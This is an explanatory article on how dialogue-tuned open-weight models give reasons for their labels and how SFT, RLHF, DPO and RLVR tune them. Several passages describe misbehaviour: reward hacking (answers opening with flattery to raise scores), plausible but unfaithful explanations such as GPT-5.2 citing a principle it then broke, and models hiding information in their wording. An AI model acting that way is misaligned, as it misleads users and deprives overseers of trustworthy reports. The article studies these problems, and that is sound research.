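# How dialogue-tuned open-weight language models explain the labels they predict

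## What does it mean for a chat model to explain a label?

Text classification means assigning a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "hate speech" or "not hate speech" for a post. A chat model, which is a language model tuned to answer users in conversation, can choose the label and, if asked, write a reason for it. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, call this reason a self-explanation because the model that chose the label also wrote the reason. Before chat models, a separate model or algorithm usually produced the explanation. When one model does both, the explanation could in principle draw on whatever determined the label, but nothing guarantees that it does.

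A model labels an invented review, "The plot drags, but the acting saves it," as positive. What could the model write to explain the label, and what would make that explanation true?

### How a language model writes a label

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text "So long and thanks for", the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

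$$P(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{u_v}}$$

Here $u_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens. The logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop is called auto-regressive generation. If the program picks "all", the most probable next token is "the", at 0.77. Each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens already produced.

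Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different text on different runs. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt produces the same text. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) use greedy decoding in their study of explanations, *The Probabilities Also Matter*, to keep random variation out of their comparisons.

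A base model is trained only to predict the next token. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The model can already answer some questions, because answers tend to follow questions in that text. Dialogue tuning, which uses example answers and then people's preferences between answers, makes it respond to requests reliably.

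A researcher gets a label from such a model by turning the classification into text for the model to continue. Jurafsky and Martin use the prompt *The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is:* and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Suppose that for the film review a model assigns 0.62 to "positive" and 0.21 to "negative", with the remaining 0.17 spread over other tokens. The label is "positive" because it has the higher probability of the two. Dividing both numbers by their sum, 0.83, gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 over the two classes alone.

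The other method is to let the model write an answer and take the label from it. Madsen and colleagues ask for the sentiment of a paragraph and instruct the model to answer only "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown". This works without access to probabilities, but a model may give an answer that isn't on the list. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer in the wrong format as an error, and under that rule some of the smallest models tested did worse than random guessing.

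With either method, the model generates the label and any accompanying reason as ordinary text, using the same loop. Nothing in that loop requires the reason to reflect the computation that produced the label.

### What open weights add

An open-weight model is one whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download. Researchers can train such a model further, for instance on explanations of a particular form. They can also read the probability it assigns to every token, including those it did not pick. Many proprietary models return only text, and Siegel and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that label probabilities are not always available for them.

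The probabilities matter because they can change a lot while the label stays the same. For example, adding one word to the film review might lower the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the label. Reading the probabilities takes some care even with open weights, because models split words into tokens differently, and when the reason comes first, the label's position varies from output to output.

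Downloadable weights also let researchers compare a model before and after tuning. The 75 models in Siegel and colleagues' 2025 study included 34 pairs of an open-weight base model and its tuned counterpart. Some open-weight releases don't allow this comparison. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on a family of fully open models, notes that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model. Fully open releases also include the training data, the code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. With these, researchers can look for the training stage at which a way of explaining first appeared.

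### What the model can write as a reason

The most familiar kind of self-explanation is free text, such as "The slow plot is a weakness, but the reviewer thinks the acting makes up for it." Siegel and colleagues chose free text for their 2024 study because it can mention background knowledge that the model used but the input does not contain. Madsen and colleagues point out that this freedom also makes free text hard to analyse, and therefore hard to check.

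A highlight is a narrower explanation, made up of words picked from the input, here perhaps "acting" and "saves". It implies that the label depended on these words. Madsen and colleagues make this explicit in their prompt, which asks for the most important words "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". In a variant called redaction, the model copies out the review and blanks out the important words itself. A highlight cannot show how the words worked together, for example that "saves" outweighed "drags".

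The model can also explain a label with a counterfactual edit, a rewritten version of the input that is supposed to flip the label. For the film review, it might write "The plot drags, and the acting sinks it" as a negative version. Only "but" and "saves" have been replaced, and if the edit is right, changing those two words is enough to flip the label. Madsen and colleagues ask for as few edits as possible, which makes sense because a wholesale rewrite would reveal little about the original. Redactions and edits remain in use. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) covers both for sentiment labels, and its prompt for edits asks for changes to exactly two words. A counterfactual edit, which the model writes as its explanation, differs from a counterfactual input, which a researcher prepares to test whether the label changes.

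A model can give its label before or after its explanation. In predict-then-explain, the output for a review might be "Positive. The acting makes up for the slow plot," and in explain-then-predict it would be "The acting makes up for the slow plot. Positive." In 2024, Siegel and colleagues tested both orders by showing base models 20 worked examples, each with one line for the label and one for the explanation, and swapping the two lines to change the order.

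An auto-regressive model generates each word from the text before it, so a label that comes first cannot depend on the written reason, though the reason can depend on the label. When the reason comes first, it is part of the text from which the model computes the label's probabilities. Siegel and colleagues found in 2025 that models that had written an explanation first tended to put more of their probability on a single label. Chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out its steps before answering, is a form of explain-then-predict.

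### Plausibility and faithfulness

A reader who finds the sentence about the acting convincing has still learned very little about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They complain that research on explanations often conflated the two.

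An explanation can convince readers without being faithful to how the model chose the label. Suppose the word "acting" appeared mostly in favourable reviews in a model's training text, and the model labels our review positive because of that word alone. Its stated reason, that the acting makes up for the slow plot, would satisfy most readers but would be false as an account of the label. Another review would show this, because the model would also label "The plot drags, and the acting sinks it" positive. The explanation "the text contains the word 'acting'" would be faithful, but it would not persuade anyone that the label was right.

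Siegel and colleagues give a real case in their 2025 paper, in which the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence described an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered "the building", and the second said that an older man is outdoors. The model gave a 99.8% probability to "neutral", meaning that the text leaves the matter open. The researchers then inserted the word "greyish" before "building" and ran the model again. This time it gave 93.8% to "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. Its explanation, that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, was sensible but didn't mention the word that had changed the label.

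Stronger models produce such cases too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) describes a traffic dilemma in which going straight kills four men and swerving kills four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve, again killing the men but this time violating the principle it had cited.

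Jacovi and Goldberg consider a persuasive explanation that does not reflect the model's actual reasoning to be worst when somebody acts on it as a true account. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive reason, and assumes the model used that reason.

However, they want faithfulness judged by degree rather than by a strict standard. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so some input will always reveal a gap between the two, and every explanation would fail a yes-or-no test. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. Mayne and colleagues use a definition that allows for degrees, in which an explanation is faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. If a model gives different diagnoses for two patients who differ only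 in age, a faithful explanation should mention age.

Siegel and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two properties. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model reached its label, and causal faithfulness if the label depended on it. An explanation written after the label can still describe the decision well, but the label cannot have depended on it, so only explain-then-predict can be causally faithful.

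Even when a model writes its reason before its label, the label may not depend on that reason. Suppose a model writes that a film's acting makes up for its slow plot, then labels the review positive. We can test the reason by replacing it with "The slow plot outweighs the acting" and having the model continue from there. If the label turns negative, it depended on the written reason, but if it stays positive, the model got the label from the review in some other way. Siegel and colleagues expect the second case to become more common, since more capable models may solve more tasks without writing anything out.

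An explanation can also describe poorly how the model reached its label, even when the label depends on it. Siegel and colleagues mention that models might come to use words in senses that differ from the human ones, or hide information in the wording, and the label would still depend on the text. A simpler case is the model that reacts to the word "acting". It may write the sentence about the acting first and derive the label from that sentence. Changing the sentence would then change the label, but nothing in the sentence shows that the word alone triggered it.

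### Why there is no answer key

Researchers grade labels against a list of correct ones, but no such list exists for explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg's reason is that people want explanations because they do not understand the model, so they cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. For similar reasons, nobody can supply verified faithful explanations for a model to learn from. Open weights do not remove the difficulty because, according to Madsen and colleagues, the models are too complex for people to analyse by hand.

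The e-SNLI dataset contains human-written explanations for sentence pairs like the one about the sweeping man, and ECQA contains them for multiple-choice commonsense questions. These explanations justify the correct label. Siegel and colleagues argue against treating them as the truth about a model, because several justifications can be equally valid and the model may have relied on something else, such as an accidental correlation in its training text. Human explanations also vary with the instructions their writers received. ECQA and the older CoS-E use the same set of questions, but ECQA's explanations are much longer. Justifications of the correct label also don't help when the model has chosen a wrong one, which is often when a user most wants to know why.

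An explanation can be useful without accurately describing how a system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words in the input when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these marks because the sensible-looking ones accompany the right answers, even though the marks would misdescribe how the system reached every answer.

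Researchers can establish something more limited. If they change one thing in the input and the label's probabilities move, the label depended on that thing in that context, and they can compare the explanation with this one fact, as with "greyish". Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank have objected that such tests measure only self-consistency, since they don't examine the model's inner workings. Siegel and colleagues answered in 2024 that a dependence discovered by intervention is a real property of the model's reasoning, and that looking inside the model doesn't guarantee a sound test. They cite a method for inferring from a model's internal activity whether it treats an answer as true, which later work found often picks up unrelated features. Their answer seems right, but each intervention establishes only one dependence, and a label may depend on many other things that nobody has thought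 to test.

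## How is a base model tuned for conversation with human feedback?

A base model continues whatever text it is given, including a request. Given "Is this review positive or negative? Explain your answer," it might write a label and a reason, or it might write more exam questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Dialogue tuning makes an answer the likely continuation by training the model first on examples of good answers and then on judgements about which of two answers is better. The second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people make the judgements and the model learns from them by trying answers and receiving scores.

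*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta tuned Llama 2-Chat, a family of open-weight chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Much stronger open models have since replaced them. The procedure is still useful for understanding what each stage does, because people supplied most of the feedback and later developers changed the procedure one part at a time.

### Example answers

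The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. It uses the same next-token training as the base model, on pairs of a prompt $x$ and a good answer $y$, and it counts errors only on the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer's earlier tokens. If the example answer contains "Positive" and the model gives that token a probability of 0.5, the token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.11. The prompt affects these probabilities, but its tokens add nothing to the loss, so the model is trained to write answers and not users' messages.

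Touvron and colleagues started with millions of examples from public collections of instructions and answers, but found many of them too uniform and too low in quality for dialogue. Results improved notably when they replaced these with far fewer examples from paid annotators, who wrote both the prompt and the answer. One example has a request for a poem about the first ten chemical elements. Another pairs a request for a brutal insult full of swearing with a polite refusal.

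The team stopped collecting handwritten answers at 27,540 examples. It had compared 180 of them with answers from the tuned model, and the model's were often just as good. More handwritten answers would have added little, so the team moved its annotation budget to having people compare pairs of answers. Choosing between two answers is also easier than writing a good one.

### Comparisons between answers

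For each comparison in the preference data, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers and chose one. The answers came from two versions of the model, sampled with different settings, so that they would not be too similar. The annotator also graded the preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure".

Suppose the prompt contains the film review about the dragging plot and asks for a label with a reason. One answer is "Positive. The acting makes up for the slow plot," and the other is just "Positive." Most annotators would choose the first. They see only the text, so their choice can reward a reason for being plausible, but not for being faithful to how the model chose the label.

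Annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately because the two can conflict. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, may be helpful to the person who asked but are unsafe. For safety, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke bad answers, chose the better of two answers to each prompt, and recorded whether each answer was safe. Only the preferred answer was safe in 18% of these pairs, both were safe in 47%, and neither was in 35%. The team left out pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

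The annotators worked in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 and totaled 1,418,091. Collection had to continue throughout the project because each round of tuning changed the model's answers, and a scoring model trained on older answers can quickly lose accuracy on newer ones. As the answers improved, the annotators found it harder to choose between them, and the share of pairs they marked as near-ties rose.

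### The reward model and its loss

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model generates during training, and people could not score that many. A reward model, trained to predict people's preferences, supplies the scores instead. Touvron and colleagues built theirs from a copy of the chat model, replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. Because the reward model starts from the same parameters, it has the same knowledge as the chat model. With less knowledge, it might give high scores to invented facts.

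The training pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score of an answer and $m$ is a margin that depends on the annotator's grade. When $m = 0$, $\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ is the predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen answer. This is the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, which is equivalent to a softmax over the two scores.

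If the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, $\sigma(0.8)$ is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. Subtracting a margin of 1 gives −0.2, $\sigma(-0.2)$ is 0.45, and the loss rises to 0.80. The chosen answer scores higher in both cases, but with the margin, the scores would have to be 1.8 apart to bring the loss back down to 0.37.

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. Training therefore doesn't set an absolute scale, and a score of 1.2 on one prompt doesn't necessarily mean the same as 1.2 on another.

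Touvron and colleagues tried two sets of margins. The small set used 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, going from pairs marked "significantly better" to near-ties, and the large set used 3, 2, 1 and 0. Accuracy on the "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% without a margin to 80.4% with the small set and 80.7% with the large one. Average accuracy over all pairs rose only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0% and 62.9%, so most of the accuracy comes from the basic loss.

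One reward model was trained for helpfulness and another for safety. A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs of answers in which it gives the higher score to the answer the annotator chose, so guessing would get 50%.

| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
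| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

The reward models are good at telling a clearly better answer from a worse one, but nearly useless when two answers are close in quality. Annotators also agree less on close pairs, so part of the problem comes from the data. Touvron and colleagues argue that pairs with a clear difference matter most for improving the chat model. That is plausible early on, when many answers are plainly bad, but less convincing as the model improves and most pairs are close.

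Splitting the reward model in two helped. The safety model reached only 56.2% accuracy on helpfulness pairs. GPT-4, which the team prompted to choose the better answer without training it for the task, reached 58.6% on helpfulness and 58.1% on safety. It scored below the specialised reward models but above the other public models in the comparison. Developers have since used language models as judges much more often.

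### From scores to a better model

Touvron and colleagues used the scores in two ways. The first was rejection sampling. The current model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes a new training example. If three answers to the film-review prompt score −0.3, 0.4 and 1.2, the model trains on the third as it did on the handwritten examples in SFT. The possible gain is the gap between the best answer and a typical one, and this gap widens as the model writes more answers.

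Only the 70-billion-parameter model went through this sampling. The smaller models trained on its answers, so human feedback reached them less directly. The team produced five successive versions. The third trained only on samples from the second and became worse at some things, such as writing rhyming lines in poems. Training on the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this.

The second way was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that the team added on top of rejection sampling after the fourth version. In PPO, the model writes one answer to each prompt in a batch, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjusted model then writes the next answers, whereas in rejection sampling all the answers in a round come from the model as it was at the start of that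 round. PPO also limits how much a single update can change the probabilities, which is why it is called "proximal".

The quantity it maximises is

$$R(g \mid p) = \tilde{R}_c(g \mid p) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(g \mid p) \,\|\, \pi_0(g \mid p)\big)$$

where $p$ is the prompt and $g$ the generated answer. $\tilde{R}_c$ is a rescaled score that combines the two reward models. It uses the safety score if the prompt is tagged as risky or if the safety score falls below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The symbol $\pi$ stands for a policy, the term in reinforcement learning for the probabilities with which a system chooses its outputs. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ the model from which PPO started.

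The last term penalizes the new model for drifting from the old one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures this drift by averaging $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$ over answers the new model writes. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and the new model makes each of them 1.5 times as probable as the old one did. The log ratio for the answer is then $200 \times \log 1.5$, or about 81. Touvron and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 for their two smaller models, which would lower this answer's score by about 0.81. They used 0.005 for the larger models.

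Without a penalty, the model could learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model. If the reward model scored answers slightly too high when they open with praise for the question, PPO would reinforce such openings, and soon every answer might begin that way. This is called reward hacking, and it produces high scores for answers that people don't like. The penalty discourages the model from moving far from text the starting model would have written. The reward model is also most accurate on text close to the starting model's.

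Human raters then compared the finished models with others on about 4,000 prompts. The largest Llama 2-Chat won 36% of its comparisons with the March 2023 version of ChatGPT and tied 31.5%. Three people rated each pair, and their agreement was modest, between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In some of the wins on factual questions, both answers were correct and the raters preferred Llama 2-Chat's style.

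### Keeping to an instruction over many turns

The early versions had trouble following instructions that were meant to last. If a user told the model at the start to act as a public figure, it did so for a turn or two and then reverted. Someone using the model to label a long series of posts in one conversation would have the same problem with an instruction such as "give the label first, then one sentence of explanation".

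Touvron and colleagues dealt with this by changing the training data, a method they named Ghost Attention. They took existing conversations and added an instruction, such as "Act as Napoleon", to every user message. With this reminder at each turn, the latest model wrote answers that followed the instruction. For training, they deleted the instruction from every message except the first, so the model had to learn to write the same answers without the reminders.

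The assistant's earlier messages in the conversation may not follow the instruction, so the team set the loss to zero on all earlier turns and trained the model only on the final answer. They built the instructions by randomly combining hobbies, languages and public figures, and shortened half of them, for example to "Figure: Napoleon".

In a human evaluation, the model without Ghost Attention could refer to its assigned hobby or persona in every case at turn 2, in 10% of cases at turn 4 and in none at turn 6. With Ghost Attention, it could do so in every case up to turn 20, where the test stopped. It also followed some kinds of instructions that were not in the training data, such as always answering with a haiku, though the evidence is only a few examples.

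### Preferences without a reward model

RLHF with PPO is cumbersome because it involves training several models and generating new text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the chat model can learn directly from the same preference data, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Their derivation begins with the goal that PPO pursues, a high reward with a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For any reward function $r$, the best possible policy has a known form:

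$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

It takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is not feasible. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

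The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the ranking loss, without a margin, gives the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

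In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The ratio $\rho(y_w)$ measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become since training began, and $\rho(y_l)$ does the same for the rejected answer. Each log ratio times $\beta$ acts as that answer's reward, so the language model also serves as the reward model. $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that including the reference model in the loss builds in PPO's penalty for drifting away from it, so DPO needs no separate term.

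At the start both ratios are 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log probability of the preferred answer from −40 to −38 and lowers that of the rejected one from −35 to −39. The two log ratios are then 2 and −4. They differ by 6, which $\beta$ scales to 0.6, and the loss falls to 0.44.

The loss would also be 0.44 if the preferred answer had dropped from −40 to −41 and the rejected one from −35 to −42. The DPO loss depends on the gap between the two, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less probable.

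Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight when the model currently ranks the pair worse. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.35, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin gets 0.65. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

In its original tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Those models are small by present standards, but later work gives better evidence that DPO scales. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which covers an earlier family of fully open models, DPO raised the average of ten benchmark scores from 51.4 to 55.9 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 61.7 to 68.8 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

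### Olmo 3 and the move to model feedback

The DPO loss does not require a person to have chosen the preferred answer, and the Allen Institute for AI makes use of this in training *Olmo 3*. The release is fully open, so the origin of the feedback is easy to trace. The two main chat versions are Olmo 3 Think, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before its answer, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly.

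Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, SFT used about 2.25 million examples, about 80 times as many as for Llama 2-Chat. People wrote some of the prompts, including about 76,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The reasoning and answers came from other language models, mainly the open-weight QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Programs checked part of this material, for instance by running code against tests generated by GPT-4.1.

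The DPO stage for Think used 200,000 prompts. For each one, the preferred answer came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected answer from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. Nobody compared the two answers, because the developers assumed that the larger model's would be better. This assumption will sometimes be wrong for a particular pair, but it should usually hold, since the larger model averaged 83.2 on ten benchmarks and the smaller one 35.1.

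The method, called delta learning, relies more on the difference between the answers than on the quality of the better one. In a test with a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, further SFT on the preferred answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO, which paired the same answers with the bad ones, raised the score from 70.3 to 72.9. The developers suspect that the preferred answers were weaker than those the model had already seen in SFT, so imitating them made it worse. Comparing them with much worse answers still provided a useful training signal. For Instruct, the developers added answer pairs judged by a language model, conversations of several turns, and length controls to encourage concise answers.

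At this stage, the model learns to write more like a strong model and less like a weak one. The developers of Olmo 3 did not collect human preferences for these pairs, but such preferences may have influenced the model indirectly by shaping the Qwen models.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, follows the same three stages. It defines RLVR as replacing the learned reward model with a deterministic, rule-based verifier, a program that checks answers. For mathematics, Olmo 3's verifier compares the final result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests, and for instructions such as a word limit, it checks whether the answer meets every constraint.

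The algorithm is a variant of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25. The right answers get an advantage of 0.75 and become more probable, while the wrong ones get −0.25 and become less probable. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the developers removed such groups and drew new prompts. They also dropped the penalty for drifting that Llama 2-Chat needed, and reported no resulting instability or over-optimisation. One likely reason is that a program comparing two numbers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

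Olmo 3 goes beyond the strict definition of RLVR because no program can check whether a conversational answer is good. For general chat prompts, another language model, Qwen3 32B, scores each answer from 0 to 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. These prompts make up 21,387 of the 104,869 in the Think model's reinforcement learning data, or about a fifth, and programs check the answers to the rest. People still supply some questions and reference answers, including exam questions by subject experts, and the developers filter the data and try out checkpoints by hand, but people do not score the individual answers the model learns from.

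The results for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model show that the stages improve different abilities. MATH contains mathematics problems, and IFEval contains instructions that a program can check were followed. AlpacaEval 2 contains open-ended requests, and a language model compares the answers with those of another system.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
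| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

DPO produced the large gain on open requests. RLVR then improved mathematics further but lowered the AlpacaEval score by about 10 points, much more than its usual variation between runs of about 1.2 points. The Think model behaved similarly. When the developers extended its reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, its score on a harder test of automatically checkable instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1, but its score on AlpacaEval, which measures a judge's preferences, fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

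Classification would suit a verifier well, since a program can compare the predicted label with the correct one. But the program would check only the label, so a correct label would earn the same reward whether the explanation was good, bad or missing.

### Human judgements in other recent models

Other developers have kept human preferences but use them differently. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open-weight model, the chip company NVIDIA trained a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgement of two answers. The reward model was itself trained by reinforcement learning, with data from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, from part of a public collection of 140,000 human preferences, and from synthetic safety examples. It received more reward when its ranking and helpfulness scores were closer to those in the data, and lost reward when it broke the required format.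 NVIDIA says it made the change because generative reward models generalize better to new cases than Bradley-Terry models do, which reduces the risk of reward hacking.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same data, with the much larger open-weight Qwen3-235B as the judge. For each prompt, the judge compares every pair of answers written by the model in training. Sixteen answers, for example, would need 120 comparisons, and the total across all prompts and rounds would be more than people could handle. The judge still learns what to look for from human preferences, but all the judging during training is automatic. The developers also adjust the rewards for length and add a bonus for concise, good-quality answers, so not everything the model learns about style comes from the judge.

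DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output a single number, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on two open-weight models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. The company first trains specialist models for separate domains, such as mathematics and coding, using SFT and then GRPO. Programs and test cases score the tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the model being trained also judges answers, using written criteria called rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering together.

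DeepSeek, the model's developer, reports that this works better with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", because the model can apply its own reasoning to tasks that the annotations don't cover. However, the same parameters produce both the answer and the score, so a mistake that affects both may go uncorrected. The rubrics and the remaining annotations are needed to guard against this.

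A single model then learns from the specialists, of which there are more than ten. It generates its own text, and at each position the training moves its probabilities for the whole vocabulary closer to those of the relevant specialists. No person or judge scores anything at this stage, so human feedback affects the released model only through the specialists, whose training it helped to guide.

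## Why can such a model give a reason with its label?

Dialogue tuning makes a model give reasons on request, but language models could write reasons before chat models existed. They learned to do so from text in which people explained their own judgements. Researchers first got models to explain their labels by training them on large datasets of written explanations, and later by including a few examples in the prompt.

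### Reasons in ordinary text

People who post film reviews usually give reasons for their verdicts, writing that a film is dull because the plot drags, or that the acting saves it. A base model predicts the words after "I loved it because" better if it gives merits a higher probability than flaws, and better still if those merits fit the film described so far. Predicting such passages well takes some skill at matching reasons to judgements, though nobody has marked them as explanations.

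It is hard to say how much of the ability comes from these passages, because they are scattered through a huge body of text. The best evidence is indirect and comes from comparing attempts, before and after large-scale pretraining, to teach models to explain.

### The e-SNLI dataset

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to an existing dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Paid annotators saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and wrote why the label was right. For the pair "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed," the annotator wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

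Some annotators used formulas such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]", which fits almost any neutral pair. The researchers searched for these formulas and collected new explanations for the 11% of cases that used them. The final error rate, estimated from 1,000 examples, was 9.6%. The rate was twice as high for entailment, where annotators often justified only part of the second sentence.

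Correct explanations are harder to produce by accident than correct labels. A network that saw only the second sentence chose the right label for 66 of 100 test pairs, because words like "sleeping" mostly appear in contradictions. A similar network wrote a correct explanation for about 7 of 100.

Camburu and colleagues then built a model that chose a label and explained it, with a separate component for each job. They trained both components at once on a weighted loss:

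$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

The explanation loss adds up errors over many words, so without a weight it would far outweigh the label loss. With $\alpha = 0.6$, label accuracy stayed at about 84%, the same as without explanations. But among the pairs the model labeled correctly, only 35% of the explanations were correct. On MultiNLI, a dataset with sentence pairs from other kinds of writing, that share was 2%, and the explanations were mostly nonsense or off-topic.

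### Label and explanation as one string

In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) replaced the separate components with a single model. They started from T5, an open-weight model that Google had pretrained on web text, and trained it to write the label and the explanation as one piece of text. If the input began "explain sentiment:" and continued with a film review, the target was "negative explanation: the acting was terrible." Without the word "explain", the target was only "negative". They could therefore train on datasets where only some of the labelled texts had explanations.

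The loss is the ordinary one for predicting text, and splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x) - \sum_t \log p(e_t \mid x, y, e_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the label and $e_t$ the $t$-th token of the explanation. If the label gets a probability of 0.9 and each of twelve explanation tokens gets 0.5, the label adds 0.11 to the loss and the explanation adds 8.3. Narang and colleagues did not weight the loss to correct for this imbalance, yet their 11-billion-parameter model labelled 92.3% of the e-SNLI pairs correctly, slightly above the previous best. Raters accepted its explanations for 90 of 100 examples, compared with 78 of 100 for those in the dataset. The model also matched the annotators' wording more closely than other people did, probably because it had learned the annotators' habits.

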